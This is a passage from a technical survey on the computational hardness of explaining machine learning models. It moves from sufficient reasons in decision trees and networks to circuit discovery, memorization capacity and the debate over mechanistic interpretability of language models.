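For a single gate, sorting the features by contribution and fixing the largest first finds a shortest sufficient reason, because the contributions add up. Suppose a loan gate gives weight 4 to a good income, 3 to savings, 2 to a steady job and −3 to debt, and approves when the sum is at least 3. An applicant with the first three and no debt scores 9. With nothing fixed, the worst possible sum is −3. Fixing the income raises it to 1, and fixing the savings as well raises it to 4, which guarantees approval.

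The features' contributions don't add up to the output in a decision tree. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from the problem of finding a smallest dominating set in a graph whose edges are arrows that never form a loop. A set of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside it has an arrow from a vertex inside it. Finding a smallest one is NP-hard even for these graphs.

The reduction gives each vertex a bit and numbers the vertices so that arrows always point to higher numbers. The tree tests the bits from last to first and outputs 1 if all of them are 1. When it reaches a vertex whose bit is 0, it tests the bits of the vertices with arrows into that vertex, and outputs 1 if any of those bits is 1.

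Suppose the arrows are 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4, and the input to explain is all ones. Vertices 1 and 3 form a dominating set. Fixing their bits at 1 guarantees output 1, because if the tree reads a 0 at vertex 2 or 4, it then reads a 1 at the vertex with an arrow into it. Vertices 1 and 2 do not form a dominating set, since the only arrow into 4 comes from 3. Fixing their bits at 1 is not enough, because if bits 3 and 4 are 0, the tree reads a 0 at vertex 4, then another at vertex 3, and outputs 0. The sufficient reasons for this input are exactly the dominating sets, so a fast method for finding the shortest sufficient reason would also find the smallest dominating set quickly.

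Finding a short reason for a network's decision requires searching through candidate reasons, and even checking one candidate is coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues reduce from the problem of shrinking a set of conditions that guarantees a DNF's output, which Umans had proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A network can encode the DNF because ReLU units can imitate logic gates. For binary inputs, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND.

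### Are trees interpretable?

People often treat decision trees as the standard example of an interpretable model. The path an input follows through a tree is a sufficient reason for the decision, and anyone can read it off. But the path can contain many irrelevant tests, and by this theorem no fast method can always find the shortest reason it contains, unless P = NP. Finding a shortest reason is easier for a single weighted sum than for a tree, but counting is harder. Barceló and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is more interpretable in general, and they don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

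The choice of questions can also favour decision trees. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) considers nine questions, such as finding one subset-minimal sufficient reason or checking that a higher income never hurts an applicant, and all nine have fast methods for decision trees. The list includes "minimum-cardinality explanations", but this does not contradict the theorem above, because the term refers to a different problem that only minimizes the number of features with value 1.

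None of the nine has a fast method for neural networks, random forests, DNFs or ordered lists of if-then rules, unless P = NP. Even if rule extraction turns a network into an exact DNF, that doesn't guarantee quick answers to such questions.

Even for decision trees, a small change to a question can make it hard to answer. A fast method can tell whether one feature, say an applicant's postcode, belongs to at least one subset-minimal reason for a decision. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) shows that deciding whether several features belong to the same reason is NP-complete, and that counting the reasons that contain a given feature is #P-complete.

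The hardness results for networks already hold with a small, fixed number of layers, so they don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues separate the two with a finer classification that treats the number of flipped features as a small parameter. Under an unproved assumption about that classification, the flipping question is harder for 36-layer networks than for six-layer ones when the weights have few digits.

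### Reasons that hold most of the time

An exact sufficient reason must keep the output the same for every combination of values of the other features, however odd, so it can include nearly every feature. A probabilistic reason only has to keep the output the same with probability at least δ over random values of the other features.

This makes the problem harder in the worst case. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that deciding whether a probabilistic reason of size k exists is NP^PP-complete. Problems in the class NP^PP combine a guess with an exact comparison of probabilities. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that NP^PP often comes up in optimization under uncertainty.

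An explanation doesn't need exact probabilities. Wäldchen and colleagues also consider a version of the problem that only requires distinguishing sets that succeed with probability δ from sets that fall short by some margin. Random sampling can then check a given set, but finding a small one is still hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest set, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. Returning all d features is never worse than a factor of d, so the theorem rules out almost any better guarantee.

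For decision trees, a program can add up the probabilities leaf by leaf, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem drops to NP. But dropping features one at a time no longer guarantees a reason that contains no smaller reason, because a set can fail while a smaller set inside it passes. In the five-bit network, suppose C is 0 and the other four bits are 1, so the output is still 1. Fixing only A keeps the output at 1 with probability 56%. Fixing C as well lowers this to 50%, because the output then depends only on B. With δ at 55%, A alone therefore passes, but A and C together fail. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, credit Arenas and colleagues with proving in 2022 that finding a reason that contains no smaller one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

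### Averaging over inputs

In all these theorems, an adversary can choose both the model and the input. An algorithm by Blanc, Lange and Tan, in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021), avoids these limits by offering a weaker guarantee. It works as if it were learning a decision tree for the model, but it computes only the path that the given input would follow. The whole tree could be far too large to write down.

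According to *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), the guarantee assumes that all inputs are equally likely and covers most but not all of them. The reasons returned may also fail on a fraction ε of the ways to fill in the other features. A person with one rejected application can't be sure that the guarantee covers it. They can test by sampling whether the reason they received usually holds, but not whether a much shorter one exists.

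Averaging helps even more if the question is which features matter overall. Bassan, Huang and Katz explain why. Suppose two random inputs agree on a set S of features. Adding a feature to S can never lower the average rate at which the model gives both the same output. If the output is 1 with probability p once S is fixed, the two outputs match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This function is convex, so splitting a case in two by fixing another feature raises the average or leaves it unchanged. In the five-bit network, fixing C raises the agreement from 54.9% to 56.6%, although it makes the output less certain for some single inputs.

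Dropping features one at a time therefore works again. For any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, this method takes polynomial time to find a subset-minimal set for the average over a given dataset. For a single decision, the same task is NP-hard, even when a dataset replaces the general distribution. There may be many equally good answers, though, since some functions of n features have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n subset-minimal sets.

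### Networks that supply their own reasons

A network can be trained to output a reason for its decision, instead of someone searching for one afterwards. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) takes this approach after showing that the search is hard even in the mildest setting, where one fixed value, such as 0, replaces every feature outside the reason. Checking a candidate then takes one run of the network, but finding the smallest reason is still NP-complete.

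Their networks have a second output that gives every input feature a score between 0 and 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason. During training, the network runs a second time with the remaining features altered. The training objective penalizes wrong predictions and changes in the prediction on the second run. It also penalizes high scores, which keeps the reason short.

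For images, an attack altered the remaining pixels, searching for the most damaging change within a limit of 0.12 per value. Bassan and colleagues compared the results with those of SIS, a method that searches for reasons in an ordinary network after training.

| Images | Share of input in the network's own reason | Passed the attack | Share of input in the SIS reason | Passed the attack | SIS time per image | Change in accuracy from the new training |
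| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | 2.4% | 98.1% | 4 seconds | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.9% | 84.6% | 195 seconds | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 seconds | −4.7% |

The trained networks needed about a ten-thousandth of a second or less. The reasons were longer for texts. On film reviews, they covered 29% of the input when a neutral token replaced the other words, and held up in 98% of cases. When random words were used instead, the reasons covered 50% of the input and held up in 96% of cases.

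These results are consistent with the hardness theorems, because the method doesn't guarantee that a reason is correct or as short as possible. On ImageNet, about one reason in five failed under attack, and passing one attack doesn't prove that no other would succeed. The limit of 0.12 also makes the test much weaker than the exact definition. About 11 of the 784 pixels in a digit were enough to fix the prediction, but only if the other 773 barely changed. The method also requires a network trained for this purpose, so it can't explain an existing one.

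### Finding the part of a network that does the work

The same questions arise inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, look for a small set of units that reproduces some behaviour on its own. They call such a set a circuit. The rest of this section uses the word in that sense, not for a Boolean circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates.

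Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this search for networks of the kind in the table above, which also make up a large part of every transformer. The basic problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most u units gives the same output as the whole network when the other units are switched off. This is NP-complete for one given input and, like finding the shortest formula, Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs at once.

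Even if a search is limited to circuits small enough to read, there are many candidates. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten units out of 10,000. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small circuit is W[1]-hard, which means that, under a standard assumption, the exponent in the running time has to grow with the size of the circuit. This remains true if the network also has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. Nor can a fast method always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest circuit, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. The percentage result does not by itself rule out a weaker guarantee, such as at most twice the minimum size.

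Several related problems are equally hard. One is finding a few units that change the output when switched off. Another is finding which units to patch, meaning to overwrite with their activations from a different input, so that the network gives that input's output.

Some more modest questions have fast answers:

- Which units respond strongly to every input in one list and weakly to every input in another? A program can check the units one by one.
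- Is there a circuit that reproduces the output on one input, together with one unit whose removal breaks it? Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal.
- Does the output survive the removal of any few units from a chosen group? This takes exponential time only in the size of the group.

Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit, meaning one that reproduces the network's behaviour but contains at least one unit whose removal breaks it. The full network reproduces its own output, so if the empty one doesn't, removing units in a fixed order must break the behaviour at some step. Binary search finds such a step among 1,000 units in about ten runs. The circuit just before that step may still contain almost the whole network.

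Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automatic method, which removes each component in turn if doing so barely changes the output, works to the extent that it finds quasi-minimal circuits. They also argue that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ partly explains why circuits that match a network on test inputs often fail on others. The gap shows that the harder problem has no general shortcut, but a simpler explanation for any particular circuit's failure is that nobody searched for one that works on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it.

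### Circuits with a certificate

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes methods that prove their circuits correct on a whole region of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance throughout the region. A second kind of certificate proves that the circuit's output stays close to the network's whatever values the units outside the circuit could take on inputs from some region.

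Certificates of this kind don't guarantee that a circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to distinguish four degrees of minimality. The network has six components, and its output is the parity of their values. Component 1 computes x₂, components 2 and 3 each compute x₁, components 4 and 5 each compute the parity of x₁ and x₂, and component 6 is always 0. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do components 4 and 5, so the output is x₂.

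| Guarantee | Example | Checks needed for n components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing some component breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | about log n |
| Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 | up to about n² |
| Removing any group breaks it | 2, 4 | n, under a condition |
| No working circuit has fewer components | 1 | exponentially many in the worst case |

The condition in the third row is that adding components never breaks a working circuit. It can fail, as with components 1, 2 and 3, where component 1 works alone but not together with component 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the certificate covers both the inputs and the outside units, with some restrictions on the regions. This is because a circuit that works whatever values the outside units take will also work when one of them joins the circuit and takes its true value.

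Under the same condition, the smallest circuit is the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every group whose removal breaks the network. Sufficient and contrastive reasons overlap in the same way. Listing only the groups of up to three components gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and in some runs the simple one-at-a-time method found a circuit that matched this bound.

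The experiments used small image models. The components were single units in the case of handwritten digits, and filters in the other cases. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image. Each circuit had to work for three images and for every image that differed from one of them by no more than a set limit per pixel, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.015.

| Task | Components | Circuit from sampling | Share of those circuits that hold on the whole region | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
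| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in these tiny regions. The certified circuits never fail there and are only slightly larger. Even so, reproducing the digit network's behaviour around three images required about half of its units. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew to 28.75 of the 31 units. For CIFAR-10, the certificate for the outside units took an hour and a half per circuit, and the circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters. Larger models cannot be certified this way until verification programs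 improve.

### From a circuit to a rule

Isolating a circuit shows which units matter but not what they compute. Each first-layer unit in the digit network takes all 784 pixels as input, so a circuit that keeps only four of them still contains more than 3,000 weights. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for descriptions at a level between single units and algorithms that people can understand.

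Even a circuit with few units and simple weights can be impossible to describe with a short list of rules. In the small threshold network for parity, removing any one unit makes the output wrong on some input. The smallest circuit is therefore the whole network, but every DNF for parity is exponentially long.

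## What the theorems say about trained language models

Most of the hard cases in the theorems are networks constructed to be hard, with weights that encode a graph or a formula. Language models are trained on ordinary text, so they could be much easier to explain than the worst case. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which is some evidence for this. But language models also learn a vast number of facts, which are hard to compress.

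### A preference for simple functions

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in networks with seven-bit inputs. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions of seven bits. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They scored a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its 128-row truth table.

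The probability of drawing a function fell exponentially with its complexity. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the two effects roughly cancelled, and each level of complexity came up about equally often. If all functions had been equally likely, almost every draw would have given a table that barely compresses.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training rows, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the remaining rows. The networks did much better than chance when the target was simple. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by starting from more widely spread weights. These networks still favoured the simplest functions over the average function by a factor of about 10²⁵, but they did clearly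 worse on simple targets.

"Simple" here means that a short program can print the truth table, which doesn't guarantee a short list of rules. Parity has a very regular table, because the second half is the first half with 0s and 1s exchanged, but a DNF for the parity of seven bits needs 64 terms.

The preference for simplicity also cannot make a complex task simple. When Mingard and colleagues capped the complexity of the functions available to the learners, the learners usually could not fit the training rows if the cap was below the target's complexity. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity also did poorly on very complex targets. A language model that predicts millions of unrelated facts has to contain them in some form, however strongly training favours simplicity.

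### The space that facts take up

The counting argument shows that most networks in a rich family have no short description, but it can't identify a specific network that lacks one. Experiments on memorization come closer to doing so. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. If a model predicts a string well enough that the string can be encoded in 104 bits, the model has stored 600 bits about it.

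As the researchers added more strings, the total each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

This total is also a minimum length for any exact description of such a model. Someone with a set of rules that gave the model's predictions could combine them with the short codes and reconstruct all the strings. Random data almost never compress by more than a few bits. The rules must therefore be about as long as the total that the codes saved. (A reproducible training run whose strings come from a short seed is again an exception, but not a set of rules.)

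At 3.6 bits per parameter, the shortest description of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 3.6 gigabytes, as much as 3,600 books of a million characters each. The weights take 16 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, so any description could be at most about 4.4 times shorter than the weights.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter varies with what it memorizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 for an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a trained model. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would need a 0.8-gigabyte description.

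These figures are capacities, and a model trained on ordinary text may use its capacity differently. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could memorize at 3.6 bits per parameter, so it can't have stored most of that text word for word. In their experiments on text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, the models stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new text.

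Morris and colleagues call this second kind of learning generalization, but it includes facts as well as procedures. They measure memorization against a larger reference model trained on more text, and anything the reference model predicts equally well doesn't count as memorized. A country's capital appears on thousands of pages, so knowing it counts as generalization, even though no general rule implies it. Storing many such facts takes a large model. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

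A long description can still be easy to understand. Nobody could read a two-gigabyte table of birthdays, but one sentence is enough to explain how to use it. If a model consisted of a few short procedures and a huge table of facts, people could understand the procedures and look up the facts.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. It describes the computation in terms of features, which are learned patterns in a model's activations that often match a recognizable property of the text. Some features act as entries in a lookup table. One responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Others favour answers in roughly the right range. In a smaller model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition. A one-line program gives the correct sums, but an explanation of how that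 model finds them has to cover all of these features.

### Counting the features too

Explanations in terms of features look short because the features themselves usually don't count towards the length. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give enough detail to count both the explanations and the features. They split the weight matrices of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into simple parts. Each part detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output, so two lists of numbers define it. In the whole model, 9,972 parts play any role, and on average about 205 of them matter for a given token.

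A part has 1,536 numbers in an attention layer and 3,840 in a feedforward layer. At 16 bits per number, this gives the following lengths. The low end of each range assumes that every part is in an attention layer, and the high end assumes that every part is in a feedforward layer.

| What the description contains | Length |
| --- | --- |
| Which 205 parts matter for one token | 180 bytes |
| The numbers that define those 205 parts | 0.6 to 1.6 megabytes |
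| The numbers that define all 9,972 parts | 31 to 77 megabytes |
| The original weight matrices | 57 megabytes |

Saying which parts matter for a prediction takes 180 bytes if the reader already knows all the parts, and several thousand times as much otherwise. The full dictionary of parts is about as long as the matrices it replaces. The count leaves out the model's table of word vectors and a separate neural network that decides which parts matter for each token.

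Verbal labels of ten words per part would make the dictionary much shorter, at about 100,000 words, the length of a long novel. But a label such as "responds to some forms of the verb 'to be'" can't exactly replace thousands of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues report that their interpretations of features are often much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active.

A long dictionary of features is useful if each feature helps explain many predictions, but less so if the features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries had even narrower features.

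The 205 parts also reproduce the model only roughly. With all 9,972 parts switched on, the predictions are almost as good as the original model's. With the less important parts fully or partly switched off, the predictions are only as good as the original model's were after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the method.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the important parts of the network to determine the prediction no matter how much of the rest stays switched on. This is close to the definition of a sufficient reason, with parts of the network in place of input features. They can't test every combination, so they search for damaging ones. On a standard measure where 0 means no difference, the predictions differed from the original network's by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 25 after 160. The important parts are therefore far from a sufficient reason in the strict sense, though Bushnaq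 and colleagues doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

### What explanations of language models recover

Unless P = NP, no fast method can always find the smallest circuit for a behaviour, but researchers can measure the circuits they do find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

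One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early layer computes whether the token is a quotation mark and which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across 20 such tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

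Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause errors. The full model made these errors, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting new mistakes correctly supports the explanation more strongly than fitting only the examples used to find it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

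The disadvantage of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Ameisen and colleagues work with ordinary models instead. They train a replacement for the feedforward layers with up to 30 million features, of which only about one or two hundred are active at each token. An 18-layer model with this replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

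To explain a single prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the result matches the original exactly because of these nodes. A more useful measure is how much of the influence on the answer passes through features rather than error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues score in two ways. The replacement score rewards paths that lead all the way back to the input, and the completeness score gives partial credit. One of their example graphs scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness.

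*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons account for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form in phrases like "the parents are". The method leaves the attention layers as they are, and someone still has to work out what each neuron responds to.

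| Study | Behaviour | Size of the explanation | What it recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Closing a string, in a sparse model | 12 nodes, 9 connections | Nearly all of the task |
| Arora and colleagues | Subject–verb agreement | About 200 neurons | Nearly all of the preference for the right verb |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Completing one acronym | 55 nodes | Completeness of 0.70 |
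| Ameisen and colleagues | Next tokens in general, 18-layer model | 10 million features | The same token on 50% of test prompts |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Next tokens in general, four-layer model | 9,972 parts | Predictions as good as after 8% to 27% of training |

Shortening an explanation usually makes it less faithful. The acronym graph in the table reached a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, but only 0.58 with 27. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted in earlier work had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means full recovery of the behaviour.

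High recovery on a narrow task can also be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the sparse-model experiments and again found small, readable circuits. But the same procedure found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the correct pronoun.

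In another test, the right pronoun depended on the first of two names. In the examples used to search for circuits, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong.

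Drori blames the circuit-extraction method, not the sparse models. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. A commenter on the post explains that a search can get almost any result from a large network by removing nodes whose effects cancel. The commenter suspects that neuron circuits have the same problem but has not checked.

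The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have other gaps. They take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain answers that depend on which tokens the model attends to. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter "B" but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

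*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more systematic problem with this kind of replacement. In a small Boolean model with known workings, the replacement turned multi-step computations into sums of single-step rules. The outputs matched, but the intermediate steps disappeared. The usual training penalty encourages this because it favours having few features active at once, and even a long lookup table uses only one entry per input.

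*Circuit-Diff* (2026) gives evidence that these dictionaries contain individual facts. After researchers edited a single fact in a model, the old dictionary's replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact but hardly changed on related prompts.

The scores have improved gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for an earlier method on the same prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still reports that a full replacement picks the same next token as the original model on only about 50% of prompts.

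### The dispute over compressibility

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that mechanistic interpretability is based on a mistake. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They think it unlikely that anyone can compress a model's behaviour that far, and add that if someone could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They also warn that compression loses rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

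Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a poor track record. Google DeepMind scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders, a method for learning features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

The counting argument and the memorization experiments support the view that a paragraph cannot completely describe a trained language model. If an 8-billion-parameter model stored 0.8 incompressible bits per parameter, its shortest exact description would be about 800,000 times as long as an 8,000-bit paragraph.

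A short description of a model's behaviour would not show that a smaller model, or one that needs less compute, could do the same job. The sparse models of Gao and colleagues have simpler circuits than ordinary ones but need far more compute to run. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules for recognizing pedestrians existed, the problem would have been solved long ago. The theorems on learning and obfuscation undermine this inference. For example, a short rule for decrypting RSA messages exists, but nobody can find it from examples if RSA is secure.

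Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is stronger. Confirming that a rule has no exceptions is coNP-complete, and random tests miss exceptions that are rare enough. Drori's pronoun circuits failed in this way on a kind of sentence missing from the search data. But the same theorems apply to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, because a claim that some broad pattern of activity always accompanies dishonesty would be just as hard to confirm for every input.

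Interpretability researchers mostly aim for less than a complete description. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They propose fully explaining a series of smaller models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, and looking for similar circuits in larger models. They also suggest training sparse counterparts of large models only on narrow, important behaviours such as deception. In early tests, they changed one value in a sparse counterpart and translated the change back to an ordinary model, which altered that model's choice of quotation mark as expected.

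Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs partial and want features at several levels of detail, so that a reader can start with broad concepts and look closer where necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to an MRI scan. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI shows which brain areas are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison better fits their own approach.

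The lower bounds don't rule out these narrower goals. A model can store gigabytes of facts and still close quotation marks by a rule with 12 nodes. The exponential bounds for parity and majority apply to flat lists of if-then rules, which neither side proposes. Transformers can be translated exactly into logic, so a symbolic description always exists, but it can be as large as the network.

The hardness of finding the smallest formula or circuit supports neither side, because a small one may still exist but there is no guarantee that anyone will find it. Some positive theorems support task-specific work. If a network computes a small decision tree and its activations linearly encode the tree's conditions, Boix-Adserà's algorithm finds the tree quickly, at least when the tree is shallow. Nobody has shown that important behaviours of language models meet these conditions.

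In a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a forum post announcing the sparse models, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. The theorems can't determine how large such a circuit would be, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a language model's goals.
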